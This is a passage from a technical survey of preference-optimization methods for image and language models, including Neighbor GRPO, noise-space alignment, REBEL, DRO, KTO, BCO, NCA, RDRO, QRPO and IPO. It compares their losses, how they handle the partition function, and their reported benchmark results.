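The settings also show how far the estimates are from real densities. For β-strands, Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2,000. At that value, a pair's gradient weight drops to 0.01 once the estimated log-ratio margin reaches 0.0023. Yet the average share of β-strands rose by 1.3 standard deviations. If the shares were normally distributed, this shift would imply true log-ratio margins of around 1.5 for typical pairs. The estimated margins were probably hundreds of times too small, and $\beta$ rescaled them, so it no longer measured the strength of a KL penalty.

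### Policies made from distances

Another way to restore probabilities is to invent a random choice that exists only during training. He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, do this for generators that follow a differential equation. They slightly perturb the starting noise to get 12 similar pictures, pick one as the anchor and define the probability of each picture $x^{(i)}$ by its distance from the anchor $x^{(\theta)}$:

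$$\pi_\theta(x^{(i)}) = \frac{e^{-\|x^{(i)} - x^{(\theta)}\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|x^{(k)} - x^{(\theta)}\|^2}}$$

They compute this at intermediate steps as well as at the end. The formula gives exact probabilities over 12 items, so reinforcement learning can use it. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each picture's reward with the group's average, then pulls the anchor toward pictures that score above average and away from the others. After training, the model runs deterministically, without a random choice.

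The practical benefit of Neighbor GRPO is speed. The paper reports 45 seconds per training iteration, against 238 for DanceGRPO, an earlier method that makes the sampler random again by adding noise at each step. When FLUX was trained with rewards from three automatic judges, its score on one of them, HPSv2.1, rose from 0.310 to 0.366 with Neighbor GRPO and to 0.371 with DanceGRPO. On UnifiedReward, which neither method trained on, its score rose from 3.211 to 3.334 with Neighbor GRPO but fell to 3.156 with DanceGRPO. In a comparison by 46 users, Neighbor GRPO was preferred to one baseline 72% of the time and to another 61% of the time.

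Kim, Choi and Han put a distance between pictures into the DPO loss. They train only the sampler's settings, such as the spacing of its steps, and leave the network unchanged. The surrogate probability of a picture falls exponentially with its distance from the sampler's output for the same noise. This distance is the squared difference between the diffusion network's noise predictions for the two pictures. They point out that the normalizing constant cancels because both candidates share the prompt and the noise. Expanding the squares shows that this is again the fixed-variance Gaussian surrogate, with noise predictions in place of pixels.

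These distance-based policies make training possible, but their probabilities do not measure how often the generator produces a given image or how far the generator has moved from the reference distribution.

### Training the noise instead of the generator

If the generator $g$ stays frozen, the only thing left to change is the noise $z$ that goes into it. The noise has a known Gaussian density, $q_0(z)$. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, define the best noise distribution by the same formula as the best policy in RLHF, with $\beta$ as the penalty strength:

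$$q^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\, q_0(z)\, e^{r(g(z))/\beta}$$

Passing noise from $q^*$ through the frozen generator gives exactly the RLHF optimum over pictures. All noise inputs that produce the same picture get the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so the picture's total probability changes by that factor too. No step requires a density over pictures, so the result holds even if none exists.

To learn $q^*$, Shin and colleagues train a second generator that turns ordinary noise into better noise, and they estimate its likelihood with an ELBO. The surrogate likelihood and its errors therefore apply to noise instead of pictures. These errors do less damage there because the frozen generator usually turns even badly chosen noise into a normal picture. For a one-step image model, the method raised the aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.46. Picking the best of 32 pictures reached 6.57 but took about 17 times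 as long. On proteins, training the generator directly with a GRPO method left no usable designs, while the noise method raised the reward and kept far more designs usable.

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, train a network that adds a correction to the noise and then restores the noise vector's original length. The correction has a learned mean $\eta\mu(z)$ and a random part with standard deviation $s$. They prove that

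$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0) \;\le\; \frac{\eta^2}{2 s^2}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(z)\|^2$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the corrected noise. Unlike the bound in Diffusion-DPO, this one can be relied on during training, because a small right-hand side guarantees a small divergence. The guarantee carries over to pictures, since passing two distributions through the same generator can never increase the KL divergence between them. Neighbor GRPO perturbs the noise in a similar way but updates the generator, so it has no comparable guarantee.

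The drawback is that the model can only produce what the frozen generator could already produce, though Shin and colleagues correctly point out that the RLHF optimum has the same restriction. Both noise methods also learn from reward scores rather than preference pairs. In principle, DPO could train the noise distribution on pairs if the noise used to generate each picture were recorded. Public datasets such as Pick-a-Pic, whose pictures come from other generators, don't provide this noise.

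## Learning from scores instead of pairs

Many datasets contain scores instead of comparisons. A reward model gives each answer a number, a test suite measures the share of tests a program passes, and users click thumbs up or thumbs down. DPO can't use these scores directly because its loss needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

### Turning scores into pairs

The usual shortcut is to take two scored answers to a prompt, label the higher-scoring one preferred, and train with ordinary DPO. This discards the size of the gap, so 9 against 8 counts the same as 9 against 1. It also discards the level of the scores. If the model's own answers would typically score 4, both the 9 and the 8 are worth learning from, but DPO pushes the 8 down. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out this conflict.

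The shortcut also creates deterministic preferences. A deterministic scorer always ranks two answers in the same order, so even a tiny lead becomes a preference of 100%. The DPO loss has no finite optimum for such a preference. If the scores were Bradley-Terry rewards, a gap of 1 would mean that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 8 would mean 99.97%, but the shortcut treats both as 100%.

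### Fitting the difference in scores

When the rewards are known, DPO's model of human choice is unnecessary. One can instead train the policy until every pair of answers has the log-ratio margin of the RLHF policy:

$$h_\theta = \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) does this by minimizing the squared difference between $\beta h_\theta$ and the score gap. $Z$ cancels as it does in DPO. The target is finite even if the scorer always prefers the same answer, and the loss pushes the margin back down if the margin exceeds the target.

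In each round of REBEL, the current policy generates new answers and serves as the reference model. If the fit is perfect, each round multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizes, so $T$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta/T$. Additional rounds therefore weaken the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model.

Gao and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds falls short of any comparison policy's average reward by at most order $\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the average squared error of the fit on the sampled pairs, and $C$ is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplied the second answer of each pair. $C$ can be large. If scores range over one point and $\beta$ is 0.1, the RLHF policy can make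 a rare answer up to $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as the reference model does.

Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B in 2024 with a related loss, *reward-aware preference optimization*. This method turns the score gap into a preference rate, $\sigma(c\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)])$, where the constant $c$ rescales the scores. The loss is the KL divergence between this rate and the policy's prediction, $\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$. DPO would have the same loss, up to a constant, if it had unlimited labels drawn at these rates.

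The two losses have the same target but weight errors differently. Suppose $\beta h$ is 5 when the target is 8, or 0 when the target is 3. The squared error is 9 in both cases. Nvidia's loss is 0.005 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, because gaps of 5 and 8 both correspond to a near-certain preference. It therefore mostly penalizes errors on pairs of similar quality.

### The scale of the scores

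Doubling every score doubles every target for $h$, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Ordinary preference data fix the scale because each reward gap corresponds to the share of raters who prefer one answer to the other, but a gap between scores from 1 to 10 doesn't correspond to a share of raters. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point gap multiplies the odds of the better answer by 22,000. The public reward model ArmoRM, which Matrenok and colleagues used, gives average scores between 0.12 and 0.20, and a gap of 0.02 on that scale raises the odds by only 22%.

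Stretching one part of the scale more than another also matters. For example, squaring the scores leaves every ranking unchanged, but the gap between 8 and 9 grows from 1 to 17, while the gap between 1 and 2 grows only from 1 to 3.

Fisch and colleagues proposed *reward distillation* in 2024. The method avoids an arbitrary scale by fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to human choices, then using the squared loss to train the policy to match the reward model's score gaps. Each pair then has a finite target on the Bradley-Terry scale, even if only one person has labeled it.

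Scores can also capture how strongly people feel, which anonymous labels can't. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, DPO ranked the medium summary first although it had the lowest average reward. Squared loss is minimized at the average score gap, so regression on the users' own scores would rank that summary last. This only works if users mean the same thing by a point. A user who spreads scores from 0 to 100 would outweigh many who use 0 to 10.

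### Do score gaps help in practice?

In their cleanest comparison, Gao and colleagues trained models to summarize forum posts with REBEL and with an iterative version of DPO. The setup was the same for both, except that DPO used only which of two summaries scored higher. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. With 1.4 billion parameters, REBEL won 55.1% of comparisons and iterative DPO won 47.2%. With 2.8 billion, REBEL won 70.2% and iterative DPO won 63.1%. REBEL moved slightly further from the reference model, which may account for a little of the difference.

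A second test used Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model generated five answers to each prompt, and DPO and REBEL both trained on the best and worst of them according to ArmoRM. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 44.9% with DPO and to 48.3% with one round of REBEL. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 34.0% and REBEL 34.5%. A second round of REBEL raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 50.0% but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.4%.

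Matrenok and colleagues found no advantage for REBEL over DPO. They trained 225 models with each method, used ArmoRM's scores for all of them and chose the best settings on separate validation data. REBEL, limited to a single round, matched DPO in one of four chat comparisons and did worse in the other three. On LeetCode programming problems, its solutions passed an average of 26.1% of tests, compared with 30.2% for DPO. Knowing the size of the gap between scores helped in the summarization experiment, but it does not help reliably.

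### Why a single score needs the partition function

All these methods need two answers to the same prompt, while users usually rate one answer at a time. With only one answer, the target for its log-ratio is

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

and $Z$ has nothing to cancel against.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 1, 0 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Then

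$$Z = 0.5\,e^{1} + 0.3\,e^{0} + 0.2\,e^{2} \approx 3.14$$

If training ignores $Z$ and fits each log-ratio to its raw score, the target probabilities sum to 3.14 instead of 1. No policy can match them, so training yields the policy with the smallest squared error. The table shows the result when the training answers come from the reference model.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
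| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Targets without $Z$ | 1.36 | 0.30 | 1.48 | 3.14 |
| Best fit to these targets | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1 |

Without $Z$, the policy favors A, although the optimal policy favors C. A should become less likely even though its score of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.9, because an answer gains probability only if its score exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is 1.14 here.

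The mistake is harder to notice with text. A typical training answer has a tiny probability, so the policy can often meet targets that are too high by taking probability from answers outside the data.

Estimating $Z$ directly means averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers from the reference model, and rare answers with high scores dominate this average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate requires about $e^{100}$ answers per prompt, more than $10^{40}$.

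### Learning the constant

Direct reward optimization (DRO) learns the missing term. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network, $V(x)$, to predict $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the prompt. Both networks minimize

$$\Big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

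They prove that the RLHF policy and the true $\beta \log Z$ are the only pair that minimizes the expected loss, provided the data distribution covers exactly the answers the reference model can produce. The pair is unique because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. In the example, $V = 1.14$ is the only value that lets the policy fit all three scores at once.

This argument holds only if each prompt has several answers. If a prompt has only one, the loss can reach zero with $V$ equal to that answer's score and the policy unchanged. DRO can still learn from such data, but only because $V$ can't memorize every prompt and must generalize from similar ones. If a prompt has exactly two answers and $V$ can take whatever value minimizes the loss, the loss becomes REBEL's squared loss on score gaps.

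Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong $V$. With $V^\pi$ as the best value for the resulting policy and $\mu$ as the distribution of the training answers, the error in any log-probability is at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_y \left|\big(V^{\pi}(x) - V(x)\big)\Big(1 - \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\Big)\right|$$

The policy in the table that ignores $Z$ corresponds to $V = 0$. Its bound is 1.14, and its largest actual error is 0.59. Because of the factor $1/\beta$, the same error in $V$ can do more harm when the KL penalty is weak.

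The researchers compared DRO with KTO, a method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, using T5 language models and UltraFeedback's scores. A language model judged the answers to 5,000 test prompts. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model. But KTO received less information, because the researchers gave it only whether each score was above or below its batch's average. DRO's advantage could therefore come as much from using the full scores as from how it handles $Z$. Replacing the prompt-dependent $V$ with one value per batch lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%, which is more direct evidence for making $V$ depend on the prompt.

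### Thumbs up and thumbs down

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, takes its form from prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define

$$u = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right)$$

and use the loss $1 - \sigma(u)$ for an answer that users liked and $1 - \sigma(-u)$ for one they disliked. The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. For numerical scores, they suggest a threshold between good and bad, with more weight on extreme scores.

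In principle, this choice of $z_0$ removes $Z$. At the RLHF optimum,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \frac{r(x,y) - \text{average reward of } \pi^*}{\beta}$$

when the divergence is for the same prompt. But measuring the divergence would require sampling from the policy, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same small batch. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative result with zero. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, and it gives every prompt in the batch the same $z_0$. Removing $z_0$ lowered the trained model's score from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

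Even with an exact $z_0$, KTO wouldn't find the RLHF optimum. If a share $p$ of users like an answer, and likes and dislikes have equal weight, the expected loss is

$$p - (2p - 1)\,\sigma(u)$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, this keeps falling as $u$ grows, however large $u$ already is. Approval rates of 51% and 99% therefore push $u$ toward the same limit and differ only in how strongly they push. When labels conflict, DPO settles at a finite margin, whereas KTO keeps pushing $u$ in the direction the majority favors.

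Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage when feedback is contradictory. They prove that a KTO update makes the majority's answer relatively more likely, whereas DPO's optimum, like RLHF's, can still favor the minority's answer. This compares an update with an optimum, and a DPO update from the reference model also moves toward the majority's answer.

KTO's loss also flattens out at both ends, so examples that the policy gets badly wrong have little effect. This protects against mislabeled data but can keep the model from learning from difficult examples.

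"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares KTO with DPO by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with each method. DPO used the pairs, and KTO treated every preferred answer as liked and every rejected answer as disliked. On GSM8K, the model scored 39.0% before training, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO was trained on only one answer from each pair. Replacing KTO's loss with a logarithmic one that doesn't flatten out for badly misjudged examples lowered the score to 42.5%, so the shape of the loss explains most of KTO's lead over DPO in this test.

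Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, stay closer to DPO. They train the implicit reward as a classifier that separates liked from disliked answers. With $a$ as the implicit reward of the preferred answer and $b$ as that of the rejected one, they prove that

$$-\log \sigma(a - b) \;<\; -\log \sigma(a - \delta) - \log \sigma(\delta - b)$$

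for any shift $\delta$. The left side is the DPO loss. Each term on the right contains only one answer, so the answers no longer need to come in pairs. The bound is tightest when $\delta$ is halfway between $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3, the DPO loss is 0.13, and the bound is 3.06 without a shift and 0.63 with $\delta = 4$. In practice, their method (BCO) uses a moving average over all the data.

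The shift $\delta$ takes the place of $-\beta \log Z$. If the log-odds of approval equal the reward, an unrestricted classifier fits them exactly, but its policy is the RLHF optimum only if $\delta = -\beta \log Z$. However, $Z$ depends on the prompt, while BCO uses the same $\delta$ for every prompt.

The bound also assumes that liked and disliked answers come from the same mix of prompts. If a model writes good essays and bad code, most liked answers will be essays and most disliked ones will be code, so the classifier could learn to tell the two tasks apart. Jung and colleagues correct for this by weighting each disliked answer by how much more common its prompt is among liked answers than among disliked ones. A small classifier estimates this weight. The correction is exact only if the two datasets differ in nothing but their prompts.

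On Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset, KTO improved win rate only about half as much as DPO did, and the classifier without a shift also trailed DPO. Adding the shift closed most of the gap and put the classifier ahead of DPO on one of the two models tested. KTO's large lead on math problems therefore doesn't carry over to every task.

### Contrasting answers with the reference model

A classifier can also learn a probability ratio directly. If half the examples come from the RLHF policy and half from the reference model, the best classifier's log-odds for an answer are exactly $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with $Z$ already included. Nobody can sample from the RLHF policy, but reference answers can replace its samples if each is weighted in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$.

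Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, follows this idea. Each prompt needs $K$ scored answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$. With $f_i$ as the log-ratio of answer $y_i$, the basic loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ w_i \log \sigma(f_i) + \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma(-f_i) \right], \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{e^{r_1/\beta} + \dots + e^{r_K/\beta}}$$

The sum in the denominator estimates $K Z$. If the answers come from the reference model, NCA recovers the RLHF policy as $K$ grows. For a fixed $K$, the optimum is the policy that draws $K$ reference answers and picks one with probabilities $w_i$. Its probabilities always sum to one, but it can't make any answer more than $K$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. With four answers per prompt, the number in UltraFeedback, the three-answer example ends at 0.50, 0.13 and 0.37 instead of 0.43, 0.10 and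 0.47. Small values of $\beta$ require much larger increases in probability, so the error grows.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, apply the same contrast to thumbs-up data. Their target is the distribution of liked answers, $p^+$. They assume that the reference model is a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\, p^+ + (1-\alpha)\, p^-$$

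where $p^-$ is the distribution of disliked answers and $\alpha$ is the share that people like. The ratio $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can then never exceed $1/\alpha$. An earlier method, DDRO, used the ratio of disliked to liked answers, which has no upper limit and made training unstable. DDRO's developers stabilized it by changing the loss, but this voided their guarantee.

Takahashi and colleagues prove that their method (RDRO) converges to $p^+$ as the data grow, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. The proof requires that the mixture assumption holds with the same $\alpha$ for every prompt and that the network can express $p^+$.

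The constant $\alpha$ is the partition function in another form. By Bayes' rule,

$$p^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{liked} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{liked} \mid x)}$$

This is the RLHF optimum with the approval rate of each answer in place of $e^{r/\beta}$ and the prompt's overall approval rate in place of $Z$. Using a constant $\alpha$ therefore amounts to assuming that the reference model has the same overall approval rate on every prompt. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the loss pushes the probability of an answer that everyone likes toward double its reference value. On an easy prompt where 80% of the reference answers are good, doubling them all would require a total probability of 1.6. On a hard prompt where 20% are good, doubling would raise their share only to 40%, while their share under $p^+$ is 100%.

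Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that real data may violate the assumption but found that the choice of $\alpha$ made little difference. They also split 6,750 preference pairs into single labeled answers and compared training on these with training on the original pairs. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

| Model | KTO | DDRO | RDRO | DPO (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
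| Qwen 1.5B | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3B | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 8B | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

DPO, which learns from pairs, did better than RDRO with both Qwen models but worse with both Llama models. On another dataset with only one answer per prompt, Llama 8B reached 17.3% with RDRO, 15.7% with DDRO and 9.3% with KTO. These runs used a tenth of the learning rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, so they may understate KTO's performance.

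### Replacing scores with ranks

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) changes the scores so that $Z$ has a known value. Matrenok and colleagues replace each score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If no two reference answers have the same score, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scale was. The sum over all answers becomes a simple integral:

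$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\, dq = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

The value of $Z$ is the same for every prompt. QRPO fits each answer's log-ratio to $q/\beta - \log Z$ with a squared loss. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77, so only answers in the top 23% should become more likely. Even the best answer should become only about ten times ($1/\beta$) as likely.

QRPO has an exact target without a second network or a shared estimate, but the target is the RLHF optimum for the quantile, not for the original score. The difference between scores of 9 and 8 now depends on how many reference answers score between them. Every answer that scores above all the reference answers gets a quantile of 1, no matter how far above them it scores.

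The closed form fails when many answers have the same score. Suppose half of the reference model's programs pass a test and half fail. Passing programs have a quantile of 1 and failing ones 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the true $Z$ is 11,087, while the closed form gives 2,203. QRPO would then train the model to make passing programs ten times as likely, which is impossible because they already have half the probability. For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating $Z$ from the observed frequencies.

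The quantile must also be estimated, which requires scoring a few reference answers per prompt. With ten answers, the standard error is at most 0.16. Estimating the quantile is much easier than estimating $Z$ from raw scores, but at $\beta = 0.1$, one standard error still shifts the target log-ratio by up to 1.6.

The next table shows the main results from the 225 runs per method. The chat figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the LeetCode figures are the average share of tests passed. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

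| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO is first or tied for first in every row, although its lead over the best alternative is often small. Matrenok and colleagues attribute its success to using the absolute score, but their settings make this doubtful. On Magpie-Air, they scored just one reference answer per prompt, so the estimated quantile was either 0 or 1 and showed only whether a training answer did at least as well as that reference answer. This differs from DPO's label, because both answers in a pair can get the same result. But it gives no more detail than DPO's label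 about the size of a lead, and REBEL, which was trained on the exact gaps, did worse than QRPO.

Their best chat results came at $\beta = 0.0003$. At that setting, the target log-ratio is 8 for an answer with a quantile of 1 and −3,325 for an answer with a quantile of 0. Training stops long before reaching the second target, so the result depends on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as on the exact value of $Z$. They consider such a weak penalty too risky for models that must handle many tasks, because nothing controls where the lost probability goes.

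The same doubt applies to their finding on length. ArmoRM's developers trained it not to favor long answers. Policies trained on its scores with QRPO and REBEL showed little tendency to favor them, but policies trained with DPO and SimPO on pairs built from the same scores tended to favor long answers. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that the correction for length is lost when scores become binary preferences. However, they measured this on Magpie-Air, where QRPO's labels were binary too. A more likely cause is what each method compares an answer with. QRPO compares every answer with the reference model, while DPO and SimPO compare it with the other answer in its pair.

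## Margin losses in place of the logistic loss

Several methods train on ordinary preference pairs but replace DPO's logistic loss with another function of the log-ratio margin $h$. Others keep the logistic function and subtract a *target margin*, a gap by which the preferred answer should win. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put many of these losses into one family:

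$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta h_\theta)\big], \qquad f \text{ convex}, \quad f'(0) < 0$$

The condition on the slope means that the first training step favors the preferred answer. DPO uses $f(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$. Tang and colleagues prove that, for any $f$, the best policy is the RLHF policy for the reward that minimizes the same loss on the same pairs. Changing the loss therefore changes the reward but keeps the KL penalty and the cancellation of $Z$.

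### The best margin for one pair

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers the first answer of a pair. The expected loss is $p\,f(\beta h) + (1-p)\,f(-\beta h)$, and its minimum depends on $f$:

- The logistic loss of DPO has its minimum at $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
- The squared loss of IPO, $\big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, has its minimum at $h = \frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$.
- The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta h)$, has its minimum at $h = \frac{1}{\beta}$ whenever $p$ is above one half.

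The table gives these margins at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | $p = 0.75$ | $p = 0.95$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 11.0 | 29.4 | infinite |
| Squared (IPO) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Hinge | 10 | 10 | 10 or more |

With the logistic loss, $\sigma(\beta h)$ equals the preference rate, and $\beta h$ is the Bradley-Terry reward gap. The squared loss also preserves the rate, which is $\frac12 + \beta h$, but $\beta h$ is not the Bradley-Terry gap. The hinge loss does not preserve the rate, because its best margin is 10 whether 51% or 99% of raters agree.

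A few other losses share the logistic loss's property. Tang and colleagues list the exponential loss, $e^{-u}$, whose best margin is half of DPO's, so if raters follow Bradley-Terry, it leads to the RLHF policy for twice the $\beta$. The Savage loss, $1/(1+e^u)^2$, has the same best margin as DPO, but it isn't convex, so it doesn't strictly belong to the family.

Under deterministic preferences, the margin $h$ grows without bound with the exponential and Savage losses, as it does with the logistic loss. The hinge loss is flat once $h$ reaches $1/\beta$. The squared loss rises again when $h$ exceeds its target, so minimizing it reduces a margin that is too large.

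Near the reference model, all smooth losses in the family resemble a squared loss. The ratio $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$ measures how strongly each loss restrains the margin, and is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. Tang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs a larger $\beta$ than IPO for the same restraint. They write IPO's loss as $(\beta h - 1)^2$, which doubles its margins in the table, so their values of $\beta$ don't match those in the IPO paper.

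### Margins add up

The margin of A over C always equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C, because each margin is a difference of log-ratios. The best margins for separate pairs may not add up this way.

Take the earlier example in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the fitted margins are:

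| Loss | Best margin for each pair alone | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 22.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 32.7 |
| Squared | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Hinge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With preference rates of 90%, the hinge loss reaches its target for the two neighboring pairs and overshoots it for A and C. With rates of 60%, it fixes only the margin of A over C, at 10. B can then lie anywhere from level with A to level with C at the same expected loss.

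These conflicts arise for any $p$ between one half and 1. At $p = 1$, margins of 10, 10 and 20 give a hinge loss of zero for all three pairs, because a margin above the target adds no loss.

The other two losses, logistic and squared, can each fit certain preferences exactly. The logistic loss can do so when the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C sum to the log-odds of preferring A to C, which is the Bradley-Terry condition. The squared loss requires the preference rates' distances from 50% to add up in the same way, as they do with rates of 60%, 60% and 70%. It cannot exactly fit most Bradley-Terry preferences.

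### What IPO fits

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues didn't start from target margins. They define a reward $w(y)$, the probability that a random rater prefers $y$ to an answer drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu$. IPO maximizes the average of this win rate minus the usual KL penalty, and the closed-form optimum from the DPO derivation then gives

$$h = \frac{w(y_1) - w(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy can multiply the reference model's odds of one answer over another by at most $e^{10}$, about 22,000, even if all raters agree, whereas DPO puts no limit on this factor.

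Estimating $w$ directly would take many comparisons per answer, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that single labels are enough. They count each pair in both orders, with a target of $1/\beta$ for the win and 0 for the loss. The two squared errors, $(h - 1/\beta)^2$ and $h^2$, add up to $2\big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ plus a constant, so the fixed target is $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. Their proof requires both answers to be drawn independently from $\mu$. If a developer instead pairs the best and worst of several candidates, the fitted margins no longer equal differences in win rate.

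*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* calls IPO "preference model free" because its derivation doesn't use Bradley-Terry. But IPO assumes instead that the average win rate against $\mu$ is the right thing to maximize. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes IPO as the RLHF objective with a different reward, with the reference model supplying the opposing answers.

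The sampling distribution $\mu$ can change which answer IPO favors. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model. In an earlier example, raters preferred A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 99%. If $\mu$ gives all three answers the same probability, B has a win rate of 64.7% and A has 53.3%, so IPO favors B. If C makes up only 5% of the sampled answers and A and B share the rest equally, A has the higher win rate, 52.6% to 50.1%.

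Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO also ranks answers by their average win rate, so it has the same sensitivity. With unlimited data and independently sampled pairs, the answers' log-ratios have the same order under both methods and differ only in their spacing.

An example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues seems to contradict this. Of its four answers, the first beats one rival 99% of the time and each of the other two 25% of the time, while the second beats every rival 75% of the time. They report that DPO picks the first answer and IPO the second. Yet if the data contain all pairs equally often, the exact minimum of DPO's expected loss also favors the second answer, because its win rates against its three rivals add up to 2.25, compared with 1.49 for the first. DPO's choice in their experiment must have come from the sampled labels or from training.

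IPO's fixed target also limits how far it can correct the reference model's rankings. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is a constant shift from the reference model's log-odds. To rank every pair correctly, the shift has to exceed the reference model's largest log-odds in favor of a dispreferred answer. At $\beta = 0.1$ the shift is 5, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 47 for the reference log-odds, so most wrongly ordered pairs would stay that way. Like DPO, IPO also controls only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so both probabilities can still fall.

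### Does the choice of loss matter in practice?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers. Tang and colleagues compared it with DPO, the hinge loss and the three other losses on summarization. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth, tried a range of $\beta$ values for each loss and evaluated the models every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000.

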